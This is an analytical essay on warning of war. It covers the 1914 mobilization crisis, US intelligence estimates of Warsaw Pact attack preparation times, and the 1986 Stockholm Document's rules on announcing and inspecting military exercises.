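**28–29 July.** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia announced that it would mobilize against Austria alone. This was partly a signal that Russia would fight for Serbia and partly a precaution, because Russian officers had been horrified to learn in 1912 that Austria had mobilized in Galicia, on their border, without their noticing. Helfferich's *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a pamphlet that argues the German case, points out that the Russian chief of staff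 gave the German military attaché his word of honour that the measures were aimed only at Austria. That was true of the partial mobilization, but the preparatory measures already covered districts facing Germany, and Sazonov's assurance to the ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany was false.

Moltke and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, drew different conclusions from the Russian preparations. Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Bethmann had thought Russia was bluffing until the news of partial mobilization convinced him otherwise, and at 3 a.m. on the 30th he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. For one night the Russian mobilization worked as a costly signal should. Later on the 30th, Moltke was urging Austria to mobilize, because every hour of delay increased Russia's head start.

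**30 July.** Russia's generals had no plan for mobilizing against Austria alone. The Tsar had approved general mobilization on the 29th but withdrawn the order that evening, and his generals now pressed him to restore it. They argued that improvising a partial mobilization would disrupt the railway timetables for a general one. *Russian mobilization* contains a contemporary version of the argument, which held that if Russia mobilized only the 13 corps meant for Austria and Germany joined in, Russia would be unable to defend its frontier with Germany, in Russian Poland and opposite East Prussia. Van Evera suspects that the officers exaggerated the technical difficulty because they thought a partial mobilization was dangerous anyway. In an article summarised in *Tsar and the War*, Sazonov recalled the chief of staff telling him that the empire would be safe only if it mobilized all its forces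 immediately. Sazonov took the case to the Tsar, who gave way, and the order went out at 6 p.m.

Sazonov seems to have believed that Russia could mobilize without a public announcement. The next morning the German ambassador astonished officials at the Russian foreign ministry by bringing in one of the red mobilization posters from the streets of St Petersburg. On 30 July France advised Russia to continue its preparations but say that it was slowing them.

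Rumours of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin late on 30 July, and reliable confirmation came at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July. At 1 p.m., about 19 hours after the Russian order, Germany ordered its own preliminary measures. It then gave Russia 12 hours to stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia did not comply, and on 1 August Germany mobilized and declared war.

Observers were quick to detect preparations, but they also believed in some that had not happened. Germany apparently took about two days to discover the secret measures that France began on 25 July. On 31 July, Sazonov told the French ambassador that Russia was responding to Austria's general mobilization and to six days of secret mobilization by Germany. Austria ordered its general mobilization only that day, after Russia. A delayed dispatch convinced General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff,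 that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least a week. Germany took its first openly declared precautions on the 29th and told the French about them. Joffre had also warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

Van Evera argues that the great powers' incentive to move first depended on how secretly a state could mobilize, how much a secret start would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no advantage in going first. He estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days in 1914. Leaders thought this could decide the war because they wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage over machine guns and barbed wire. If they had understood how strong the defence was, Russia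 could have risked being late. Van Evera calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure."

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that when acting quickly gives a military advantage, two governments that would both prefer peace can still end up fighting, because each knows that the other is afraid of being second. He saw the railway mobilizations of 1914 as an example. The timetables put a government at a disadvantage if it paused once mobilization had begun, which was when a pause would have been most useful.

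The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, however, thought it acceptable for Germany to mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria, since it would still finish mobilizing sooner. On other occasions he argued for moving first, so his remark is not conclusive, but it shows that the timetable left some room for choice.

Trachtenberg disputes the idea that military schedules took control away from governments. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), he argued that political leaders chose general mobilization knowing it would bring war. His later essay adds that Bethmann began pressing Vienna to compromise because Russian military measures had made the danger of war real, so without those measures there might have been no serious negotiations for general mobilization to interrupt. Trachtenberg still accepts that mobilization did interrupt them. He also thinks that German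 generals were pressing for action mainly because of what they were learning about Russia.

Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, while Russia and France mobilized because they expected a German attack within days. If he is right, Russian restraint would at most have postponed the war. There is good evidence that German leaders were thinking about a preventive war, one fought now to avoid a harder one later. Bethmann said afterwards that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense," and that the army had told him it could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

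This fear came partly from judging Russia's intent by its military posture. Shortly before the crisis, the Kaiser reportedly saw Russia's new railways as preparation for a great war that might begin in 1916. Stephen Schuker, another participant in the debate, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis still finds their fear reasonable. Both can be right, because the railways would have ruined the German war plan whatever Russia intended. The evidence as a whole suggests that the mobilizations explain the timing of the war's outbreak on 1 August better than its causes.

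Pre-emptive wars are also rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and looked for those that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Most governments that fear an attack evidently do not strike first, partly because the side that does takes the blame. Reiter counted only wars, however, so his study cannot show how many crises the same fear made more dangerous. His three cases also include the First World War, which Copeland would presumably leave out.

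### When the warning itself triggers the attack

The usable margin assumes that more preparation time for the attacker is good for the defender. For Germany this was true only in part, because its planned response to a Russian mobilization was to defeat France. Suppose that Russia needs 14 days to prepare, Germany takes one day to detect this and one to decide, and the campaign in France takes the four weeks that the General Staff reportedly expected:

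14 − 1 − 1 − 28 = −16 days

A small German force would have to hold the east alone for at least 16 days. It turned out to have 16 divisions in East Prussia against 26 Russian ones. Each day that Berlin spent checking reports or negotiating would lengthen this period by a day. A government that plans to meet an attack at its own border may also lose ground by waiting, but it can often take a day to find out whether the reports are true. Germany's plan made such a delay more dangerous, so early warning encouraged Germany to attack before it knew whether Russia would.

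Slow preparation therefore gives warning, but whether the warning makes anyone safer depends on the plans of the state that receives it. The premise that peaceful states seldom prepare for war did not hold in 1914, because Russia had strong reasons to mobilize whether or not it wanted to attack. Its mobilization was good evidence that it would fight for Serbia, but much weaker evidence that it would invade Germany if Germany took no action. The Tsar's promise to hold his troops back may well have been sincere, but he could have withdrawn it at any time, and after two weeks his army would have been ready to march.

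## How NATO estimated its warning time

During the Cold War, the armies that most worried Western governments belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with six East European states. Many of their units, like the armies of 1914, needed reservists before they could fight. NATO wanted to know how much warning it would have of an attack, and American intelligence agencies tried to estimate this. They set out their joint judgments and their disagreements in secret National Intelligence Estimates, issued by the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies.

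Two of these papers, both from the Director of Central Intelligence and now declassified, show how the agencies estimated warning time: *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (NIE 4-1-78, 1978) and its successor, *Warning of War in Europe* (NIE 4-1-84, 1984). In both, the agencies thought a Pact attack highly unlikely, so they were estimating what NATO would see if they were wrong.

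### Four ways to attack

The agencies measured an attack by the number of fronts in it. A front usually had three to five armies, with about 600 aircraft and, after full mobilization, about 400,000 men. An attack with more fronts would be stronger but would take longer to prepare and be harder to hide. The agencies picked four points at which Soviet leaders might stop preparing and attack. For each, they took the time needed to prepare the attack and subtracted the time needed to detect the preparations. A two-front attack, for example, took about four days to prepare and one to detect, which left three days of warning.

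| Attack in Central Europe | Divisions (1978) | Preparation (1978) | Detection (1978) | Warning (1978) | Preparation (1984): minimum; realistic | Warning (1984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10–15 Soviet, perhaps several East German | Under 24 hours | Within hours | Hours, perhaps with no firm judgment before the attack | About 24 hours, for a few divisions | Hours, perhaps with no firm judgment before the attack |
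| Two fronts | About 40 | About 4 days | 1 day | 3 days or more | 5–6 days; 7–10 days | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts | 50–60 | About 8 days | 1 day | 7 days or more | 8–9 days; 10–12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | About 90 | About 2 weeks | 1–2 days | About 12 days | At least 15 days; up to 3 weeks | At least 13 days |

The agencies based their warning times on the minimum times of 1984, which assume that nothing major goes wrong, so the figures are cautious. The realistic times allow for bad weather, breakdowns and confusion. With those times and the same one-day allowance for detection, NATO would have six to nine days of warning of a two-front attack instead of four or five.

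The agencies saw virtually no chance of a standing start, an attack by forces at their normal peacetime readiness. They had no evidence that the Pact was planning one. Soviet divisions in East Germany could move quickly, but their supply units were far below wartime strength, and the Pact would need at least several days to set up a command structure for whole fronts. The attackers might win some early battles, but NATO might then mobilize almost as fast as they did. By 1984 the agencies doubted that even the first attacks would go well. Pact units usually took days, weeks or even months to prepare for a large scheduled exercise, so an attack order without notice could surprise Pact commanders as well as NATO.

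### What analysts expected to see

The Pact also expected warning, so it did not keep its armies fully ready for war. Soviet planners believed that a "Period of Threat" would come before any major war and give them time to mobilize. They therefore left much of their preparation until then, and most of it would be visible.

The Pact had a formal alert system. In peacetime its forces were at Constant Combat Readiness, which meant routine training. At Increased Combat Readiness, staffs would go on alert, troops would return to barracks, and units would call up a few reservists and prepare to receive more. At Full Combat Readiness, the Pact would mobilize completely, put wartime commands in charge, deploy its units, and move nuclear warheads from storage to the units that would fire them.

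A parallel set of alerts covered government and the economy. The army would have to take control of transport early, and reorganising the trains would probably take weeks. Factories would switch to war production. The agencies also expected a propaganda campaign and, as the crisis deepened, widespread arrests of potential dissidents, since Soviet leaders could not be sure East Europeans would support the war.

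In 1978 the Director of Central Intelligence reported that American intelligence agencies could recognise a move to full readiness within one day and tell American leaders. They were already watching normal civilian and military activity almost in real time, and the preparations would be too large to pass for normal. A two-front attack would need more than 750,000 men and some 250,000 major items of equipment, part of which would have to travel over 200 kilometres. For three fronts, the Pact would have to add about 600,000 men to the roughly 950,000 already in its ground forces in the region, and bring some 30 divisions up to strength, all in eight days. The agencies thought the Soviets' best hope was to mislead NATO about the scope and purpose of these preparations. The Soviets could also jam or destroy American satellites, but this would be a strong sign of war.

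The one-day claim is hard to assess. The agencies repeated it in 1984 but admitted they had never seen the Pact prepare on the scale a war with NATO would require. Their confidence came from watching exercises and smaller operations, such as the Soviet interventions in Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. They were also unsure they could always tell an exercise from preparations for war. Governments tried to reduce this problem at Stockholm in 1986 by agreeing to announce exercises. The published text of the 1978 estimate omits many of the specific indicators for secrecy, so outsiders can't check how many the Pact could have hidden.

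### Warning of war and warning of attack

Within a day, the agencies expected to be able to tell leaders only that the Pact was taking steps that would enable it to go to war soon, and that events had made war more likely. They did not expect their first warning to include whether, when or where the Pact would attack. The Soviets might make the same preparations because they feared an attack, wanted a stronger position in a crisis or were planning to act somewhere else.

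In 1984 the agencies called this "warning of war" and distinguished it from "warning of attack," a judgment that the enemy also intends to strike in the near future. Every warning time in the table is for warning of war. The agencies gave no figure for warning of attack, which they thought would usually be possible only late in a crisis. They believed Soviet leaders might make the final decision only hours before the attack.

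The agencies had made no clear prediction about what Moscow would do in two recent crises of this kind. On 2 December 1980 they warned that Soviet forces were preparing to intervene in Poland, but said they did not know whether Moscow had decided to do so. In April 1981 they warned that the Soviets could intervene with little further notice, and again said they did not know whether Moscow had decided. The Soviets never intervened. In Afghanistan, the agencies suggested in September 1979 and again on 19 December that the Soviets might be willing to use force. Their third memorandum, on 25 December, correctly reported that the invasion had probably begun.

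According to the Director of Central Intelligence in 1984, the intelligence agencies were confident that they could detect and correctly report the Pact's capabilities and readiness, and they expected to agree about them throughout a crisis. They were much less confident about judging hostile intent, which "might become apparent only in the act of war itself," and their agreement about it could come late.

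The agencies also doubted their own method of calculating warning time. For their calculations, they had always assumed that the Pact would start from its normal peacetime posture and prepare as fast as it could. But they expected war to follow a long deterioration in relations and a severe crisis, during which the Pact would probably raise its readiness. In 1984 they called their method an "artificial construct" with little relevance in a crisis, although readers had come to treat its results as the main conclusion.

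The agencies considered a gradual build-up more likely. Over weeks or months, the Pact might call up men for its supply units or change its training without declaring an alert. Analysts would probably notice such steps within days but might take them for exercises or routine improvements. According to the 1978 estimate, these early steps could shorten the final preparations by a day or more. In 1984 the agencies thought that raising readiness in advance could shorten them greatly. They still expected the Pact to leave general mobilization and large deployments until last, because these were so provocative, and to recognise that last stage themselves within a day. By then NATO would have received many vaguer warnings, and might have either prepared in response or grown used to them.

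### Whether NATO would have used the time

Some people in the West thought these estimates were too optimistic. In 1976 Robert Close, a Belgian general, published a book arguing that Soviet forces could reach the Rhine within 48 hours. In January 1977 the American senators Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett reported that the Pact was acquiring the ability to attack with only a few days' warning. On this view, NATO should plan to fight with the troops it had in place, since reinforcements might arrive after the battle was lost.

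The intelligence agencies rejected the standing start, but they disagreed about what might lead the Soviets to attack after four days of preparation. All of them thought such an attack extremely unlikely except in an emergency. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought the Soviets would try it only if they believed that NATO was about to attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence staffs of the armed services thought that a NATO mobilization might be enough. If NATO called up troops to strengthen its position in a dispute, the Soviets might attack before it could finish, much as Germany declared war on Russia in 1914 after Russia mobilized.

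Army intelligence went further and thought an attack was most likely after four to eight days, because the balance of forces would then favour the Pact most. The other agencies replied that there was no agreed way of calculating that balance, and that several methods put the Pact's best moment later. They also thought Soviet planners would choose superior numbers over surprise if they could not have both. Soviet doctrine and planning habits support the majority view. But the Army had to assume only that the Soviets would think waiting helped NATO more than it helped them, not that they would be reckless.

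The political scientist Richard Betts thought that both sides of this debate paid too little attention to what happens after a warning. He argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980–81) that sudden attacks succeed mainly because leaders disbelieve the warnings they receive or delay acting on them. Stalin received many warnings before the German invasion of 1941 but held his army back for fear of provoking Germany. Israel's leaders learned before dawn on 6 October 1973 that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, but spent hours arguing about how many reservists to call up.

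NATO had particular reason to worry about this, because its main stages of alert required the agreement of its member governments. In 1984 the agencies also expected leaders to hesitate, because some analysts would disagree, mobilization was expensive, and the Soviets might see it as a threat. The agencies had no single recognised document for announcing that war was likely. Their warnings would reach leaders through many channels, including what they called an "old boy network," and with different interpretations. The agencies concluded that the last step in warning was "a policy decision, not an intelligence one." They promised at least 13 days before a five-front attack only if leaders reacted promptly to the first warnings.

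For much of the 1970s, American defence planners' standard case gave the Pact 30 days to mobilize and NATO 23, because they assumed that NATO would start a week late. If analysts needed only one day to recognise a mobilization, governments had about six days of that week to decide. A 30-day mobilization left room for this delay. With the same delay, a two-front attack on the 1978 timetable would begin three days before NATO started to mobilize, and a three-front attack would begin one day after. Governments might well decide faster in an obvious emergency, though a quick build-up would also give them less evidence.

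The harm done by a delay would also depend on how quickly NATO could respond. A Soviet assessment of 1974, which the American agencies thought prudent and perhaps exaggerated, estimated that NATO could get its first ground units into position within two days. Three days of warning would be enough for that if leaders decided within a day. Reinforcements from America would take longer. By 1984 Pact planners believed that the United States could send six divisions and 60 squadrons of aircraft to Europe within 10 days. With seven days' warning of a three-front attack, they would arrive three days late even if the president ordered them to leave at once. With 13 days' warning of a five-front attack, they would arrive in time if he decided within three days. NATO therefore had the most time to bring in reinforcements against the largest attack and the least against the one that relied on speed.

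### Why the estimates grew in 1989

By 1989 the agencies had raised their estimate of NATO's warning time from days to weeks. A classified study for the US secretary of defense estimated 33 to 44 days in the most likely circumstances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds*, published that November. The study treated two scenarios as outdated, an attack from a standing start and an attack after two weeks of mobilization. Those scenarios were part of the reason NATO had kept its forces at high readiness during the 1980s. The study also concluded that the Pact had been unable to launch a massive attack quickly for several years, since before the latest Soviet cuts.

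The estimates had already begun to rise that February. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), the agencies judged that the Soviets needed at least two to three weeks to prepare their existing forces in Central Europe for a sustained offensive. In September the Director issued an update to the 1984 estimate. The agencies now thought the most likely attack would have four fronts in the first wave and one or two behind them. They expected about four to five weeks' warning of such an attack, even before counting the cuts that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced.

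They gave three reasons for the increase. Soviet planners had come to see NATO as a tougher opponent, so they would want a larger force before attacking. Soviet peacetime readiness had changed. The agencies had also learned more about how the Soviets would go from peace to war, which means some of the extra warning time had probably existed before anyone in Washington knew about it.

Gorbachev's cuts added about two weeks to NATO's estimated warning time. In December 1988 he had promised to withdraw six tank divisions and 50,000 men from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to assault river crossings and to land from the air. The planned withdrawals eventually included 5,300 tanks, half of all Soviet tanks in Central Europe. Most of the Soviet Union's allies announced cuts of their own. To have a good chance of success in an attack, the Pact would now have to bring forward the equivalent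 of at least two fronts from the western Soviet Union. Many of the divisions there were at only a small part of their wartime strength, so the Soviets would have to fill them with reservists, move them west and train them.

*The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990), by the National Intelligence Council, which coordinated such estimates, lists the new preparation times alongside the old ones.

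| Fronts in the first wave | 1984 estimate | Before the cuts, without training | Before the cuts, with training | After the cuts, without training | After the cuts, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10–12 days | 7–14 days | 14–21 days | 9–16 days | 35–45 days |
| Four | No estimate | 14–21 days | 28–35 days | 18–25 days | 40–50 days |

The National Intelligence Council gave NATO's warning time for a four-front attack as 40 to 50 days. Strictly, that is the time needed to prepare the attack, but if detection took only a day, the difference is small.

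Much of the increase comes from allowing time for training. The 1984 times left out special training for newly mobilized troops, although the agencies noted then that the weaker divisions would need about 30 days of preparation, plus the time to move, to reach a minimum standard. Without training, preparing a three-front attack would take 9 to 16 days after the cuts, close to the 10 to 12 days estimated in 1984. The longer times therefore assume that the Soviets would be unwilling to attack with reservists who had not trained together. The agencies thought the Soviets would consider such an attack highly risky, but could not rule it out. A cautious NATO planner in late 1989 might therefore have counted on 18 days before a four-front attack rather than 40.

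NATO could also have shortened its own warning time by disarming unilaterally. All the figures assumed that it kept its forces at their existing strength. The agencies warned that if it cut them, the Soviets might think a smaller force sufficient and could get that force ready sooner.

By April 1990 political change had made these calculations out of date. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Moscow had agreed to remove all its troops from Hungary and Czechoslovakia by mid-1991. East European armies had made up nearly half of the Pact's first wave, and Soviet reinforcements had to cross their countries to reach the front. Soviet planners could no longer count on those armies or on passage through those countries. The agencies concluded that the Pact did not then pose a significant offensive threat to NATO.

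The cuts were also evidence of Soviet aims, because the Soviet Union was giving up an existing ability to attack. The agencies thought Gorbachev's main motive was to free money and workers for the civilian economy, and they saw the cuts and his arms control proposals as convincing signs that he meant to reduce the military burden. A government preparing for war soon would have been unlikely to send half its forward tanks home. But the Soviets could have brought them back. In October 1989 analysts found that the Soviets were keeping the tanks they withdrew from Eastern Europe and using many of them to replace older models in units at home. Returning them would have taken time, and NATO would have had a good chance of seeing the trains carrying them.

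## The Stockholm Document: what had to be announced, and when

A large exercise can look like the first stage of an attack. In 1968 the Soviet Union used a supply exercise to disguise its build-up against Czechoslovakia, calling up reservists, taking over civilian resources and moving troops across Poland with everything they needed to stay in the field. *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, by the American analysts Blackwill and Legro (1989), describes this as a standard form of deception. It adds that a Soviet army planning to attack might have needed the training anyway, because many of its conscripts were inexperienced and its reservists out of practice.

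The length of an exercise offered some evidence of intent. Most exercises in both alliances lasted four to twelve days, and the few Warsaw Pact exercises that ran longer coincided with political turmoil or Soviet intervention in Eastern Europe. But a neighbour relying on length alone would have no reason for suspicion until the thirteenth day.

### The Helsinki rule of 1975

The first attempt to deal with the problem was part of the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975. They agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A state that arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice only had to announce it as early as possible. In the Soviet Union, the rule covered only the area within 250 kilometres of its European borders. States chose whether to invite foreign observers and what to show them. Lundin (2019), a Swedish diplomat who worked on the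 next agreement, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* that people joked that CBM, short for confidence-building measure, stood for "calorie building meals." Lundin says that hosts fed their visitors well but told them hardly anything useful.

Between 1975 and 1986, NATO countries announced 69 exercises and the Warsaw Pact announced 28. More than half of NATO's were too small to require notice, compared with four of the Pact's. The Soviet Union ignored the notification rule altogether during the Polish crisis of 1980–81. It did not invade Poland, so a state could break the rule to frighten a neighbour as well as to attack one.

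### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspection

The same 35 states opened talks on stronger rules in Stockholm in January 1984. The chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, that openness could be useful. According to Lundin, Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres on which five black arrows ran into West Germany. He said the Soviet Union would not wait to be attacked as it had in 1941, so its troops practised attacking, and it could not let the enemy see its plans. His objection is good evidence that exercises revealed something about war plans, at least to an observer who could watch them closely.

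In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government ordered the military to accept inspections. The Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The negotiators had until 19 September to finish, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the Stockholm Document on the 22nd. It took effect on 1 January 1987 and covered all of Europe as far as the Urals except Albania, which had not taken part.

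### What the text required

The U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) reproduces the text in numbered paragraphs. The main duties depended on the size of the military activity.

| Activity | Duty of the state concerned | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | List it in a calendar by 15 November of the year before, and give notice 42 days ahead | 29, 31, 55 |
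| Amphibious landing or parachute drop by at least 3,000 troops | The same | 29, 31, 55 |
| At least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 in a landing or drop | Also invite every other state to send up to two observers | 38, 41 |
| More than 40,000 troops | Also announce it by 15 November two years before; no exercise at all unless the calendar lists it on time | 59, 61 |
| More than 75,000 troops | No exercise at all unless the state made the two-year announcement | 60 |

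The consequences of missing the two-year announcement differed between the two limits for the largest exercises. A state that missed it for an exercise of 60,000 troops had broken a rule but could still hold the exercise if it listed it in the next calendar, while an exercise of 80,000 troops could not go ahead. An exercise below both limits could go ahead even if it was not in the calendar, though paragraph 62 asked states to keep such additions few.

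The figure of 13,000 included support troops, and the rule applied only if the force was organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. It covered troops concentrating in an area as well as troops on exercise, so a state could not avoid giving notice by calling its build-up something else. But a Soviet division had 11,500 to 12,500 men, so it could usually exercise on its own without notice. The Soviet Union also flew about 125,000 new conscripts into Eastern Europe in its twice-yearly rotations and took others home. It did not have to announce these movements because the men did not travel in organised units. Blackwill and Legro note that the rotations worried Western governments, which could not always tell quickly whether the outgoing troops had left.

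A notice had to give the purpose of the exercise, the numbers of troops, tanks and guns, the divisions taking part, and the dates and map coordinates of each phase. Other governments could check these details. If a state had announced 250 tanks and satellites showed 500, they could ask it why.

Copies of the text give different troop thresholds for inviting observers to an exercise. Paragraph 38.4 of the OSCE's online version, *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), gives 7,000, while the U.S. State Department's copy gives 17,000. The higher figure is almost certainly right. It also appears in Darilek, in Blackwill and Legro, and in *No Sudden Moves*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published the week the conference ended. A threshold of 7,000 would have made little sense, because most exercises that small did not have to be announced.

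Suppose that a state wanted to hold an exercise with 80,000 troops, starting on 11 September 1989. It would have had to meet these deadlines:

- 15 November 1987: tell all the other states about the plan, with its purpose, size, area and approximate dates.
- 15 November 1988: list the exercise in the calendar for 1989, with a 14-day period in which it would start.
- 31 July 1989: give full notice, 42 days ahead, and invite observers.
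- 21 August 1989: receive the other states' replies, if it sent the invitations on 31 July.

The first announcement came 22 months before the exercise. Because the deadline was always 15 November, the interval ranged from about thirteen and a half months for an exercise on 1 January to more than two years for one at the end of December. For an exercise of 60,000 troops on 1 January, the calendar deadline it had to meet to go ahead fell only 47 days before, hardly earlier than the ordinary notice.

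### Inspections

Any state that doubted whether another was complying could demand an inspection. It had to give reasons, but a dispute about them could not delay the visit. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspection had to end within 48 hours of their arrival in the area.

If a government requested an inspection at 8 a.m. on a Monday, it had to have an answer by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and its team could enter the country by 8 p.m. that evening. If the team took another six hours to reach the area, it could stay until 2 a.m. on Friday. The whole process would take almost four days. In 1978, NATO's analysts had thought the Pact would need about that long to prepare a two-front attack. But a refusal would give warning within a day, because the other state had no right to refuse a government's first request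 that year unless it had used up its quota of inspections.

An inspection team had at most four members. They could survey the area from the ground and the air with their own cameras and binoculars, but the host could keep them out of military installations and vehicles. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Together, these inspections entitled foreign inspectors to only about six days a year at suspected exercises in the whole European part of the Soviet Union. They therefore depended on satellites and other intelligence to decide where an inspection would be worthwhile.

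### Why a breach was evidence

None of these rules slowed an army down. Divisions that could reach the border in four days before 1987 could still do so afterwards, but the rules changed how an observer could interpret their arrival. Before the agreement, a large concentration of troops might well have been an exercise that nobody had mentioned. Because a peaceful state was now supposed to announce such an exercise six weeks ahead, an unannounced concentration was much harder to explain innocently. *No Sudden Moves* argued that a state that broke the rules would invite others to conclude that it was preparing for war.

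In the earlier invented case, harmless preparations are common, so seeing preparations raises the estimated chance of attack only from 2 to about 6 per cent. Suppose that peaceful states announce nearly all their troop concentrations, and that half of the attackers whose preparations are visible announce theirs as cover.

| What observers see | Months before an attack | Other months | Chance of attack |
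|---|---|---|---|
| Any large concentration, with no rule on notice | 95% | 30% | 6% |
| Announced exercise | 47.5% | 28% | 3% |
| Unannounced concentration | 47.5% | 2% | 33% |

The rule makes ambiguous exercises easier to interpret by separating the announced from the unannounced, but only if some attackers fail to announce. If every attacker gave proper notice, the rule would add almost nothing to warning, because an announced exercise would still mean about a 6 per cent chance of attack and an unannounced one would be a sign of carelessness or intimidation.

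An attacker had some reason not to comply with the requirement for 42 days' notice. In 1984 American analysts thought that the Pact could prepare a five-front attack in as little as 15 days. A government that decided on war during a crisis could not have used a lawful exercise as cover unless it waited six weeks or had already announced one.

The agreement probably did more for the usable margin by shortening decision delay than by lengthening preparation time. The RAND analyst Paul Davis (1988), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, thought that signs of a coming attack would probably exist with or without limits on military activity. Limits would make the signs less ambiguous, so allies would be more likely to respond early and together. Blackwill and Legro similarly thought that a clear violation would help leaders persuade themselves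 and their voters that they had to act.

Governments might still not respond to a broken rule. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1968, NATO did not respond to signs of an intervention, and West Germany moved an exercise away from the border to avoid provoking anyone. Blackwill and Legro doubted that Western governments would respond much more strongly to a broken rule if their own countries were not in danger. Some also feared that the rules would restrain NATO more than the Pact, since democratic governments might hesitate to break them by mobilizing on uncertain evidence. Blackwill and Legro were less worried because they expected intelligence agencies to be able to establish that the Pact had broken a rule.

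### The exception for alert exercises

Paragraph 32 exempted activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved" from the 42-day rule, because a commander cannot test whether troops can leave barracks in an hour if they have known the date for six weeks. A state had to announce these activities only when the troops started. Under paragraph 54, it did not have to invite observers unless the activity lasted more than 72 hours.

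The exception for alert exercises left a large gap because it depended on whether the troops had notice. A general staff could plan an alert exercise for months and still announce it at the last minute. Other states had no practical way to check what the soldiers had known beforehand. The limits on activities above 40,000 and 75,000 troops applied only to those "subject to prior notification," so alert exercises of any size seem to have been exempt. Darilek concluded that a state could still use large alert exercises with impunity to intimidate a neighbour in a crisis.

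If 60,000 troops left barracks for an alert exercise at 6 a.m. on a Monday, their government would have to announce it at that moment but would not have to admit observers before 6 a.m. on Thursday. If it sent most of the troops home on Wednesday night, it would never have to admit any. Another state could shorten the wait by demanding an inspection on Monday morning, which would put a team in the country by Tuesday evening. But the host had to accept only three inspections a year, and it could exhaust that quota by calling enough alert exercises.

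The exception suited Western governments as well as the Soviet Union. Early in the negotiations Lundin suggested letting states hold larger exercises if they announced them further in advance. Western governments rejected the idea because NATO expected to fight at short notice, and they thought they needed large alert exercises to practise doing so. The exception survived in the later Vienna Documents, the last of which was in force during Russia's build-up around Ukraine in 2021–22.

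### How states complied

States sent one another their first calendars in December 1986. In 1987 they announced nearly 60 exercises, about a third of them large enough for observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987). Blackwill and Legro count 66 by the two alliances across 1987 and 1988. The totals are hard to reconcile, even allowing for exercises by neutral countries, so they are only a rough guide. Every East European member of the Pact except Romania announced a national exercise in 1987, which only Hungary had done before. American officials claimed some evidence that the Pact was grouping unrelated activities to make them large enough to announce, presumably to look more open.

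The first challenge inspection took place near Minsk in 1987. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise of 15,000 troops, which was too small to require observers. American intelligence noticed parts of a tank division and a motorized rifle division and suspected the real number was higher. The United States asked for an inspection, and the Soviet authorities agreed almost immediately. Four American officers flew in from Frankfurt and spent two days inspecting about 20 square miles by jeep and helicopter. They could not enter headquarters or command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was the size the Soviet Union had announced.

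The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey. From 5 to 7 October 1988 it inspected an area in the south of England. A British minister told Parliament that this was the only Warsaw Pact inspection in Britain so far (Hansard, 1989). Joseph Schärli, who had taken part in the Stockholm negotiations, examined 18 inspections and concluded from the reports that states had meant to follow the rules in all of them. He also mentions rumours that some inspections had not always been conducted in the spirit of the agreement.

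Observers saw more of NATO's exercises than of the Pact's. NATO let observers into its command posts for map briefings, while Soviet officers pointed out their command posts from outside. A West German officer who had seen the results said NATO had learned little new about Pact forces and had not expected to. Lundin found that some Western commanders worried about letting Pact observers watch reinforcements arrive in West Germany.

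This record is good evidence that the inspection system worked in peacetime, but weak evidence that it would have worked before a war, because a state holding a genuine exercise has every reason to let inspectors in. The inspections did make acceptance a habit, and a state that refused one after so many others had agreed would have struggled to explain why.

### Objections

Paragraph 101 made the measures "politically binding," so a state that broke them did not violate a treaty. The lack of legal force was probably less of a weakness than it sounds, because a government that has decided to invade its neighbour is already prepared to violate international law, and one more treaty would not stop it. The rules were useful because they made preparations for an invasion easier to recognise, and a political promise could do that as well as a legal one, provided that peaceful states kept it.

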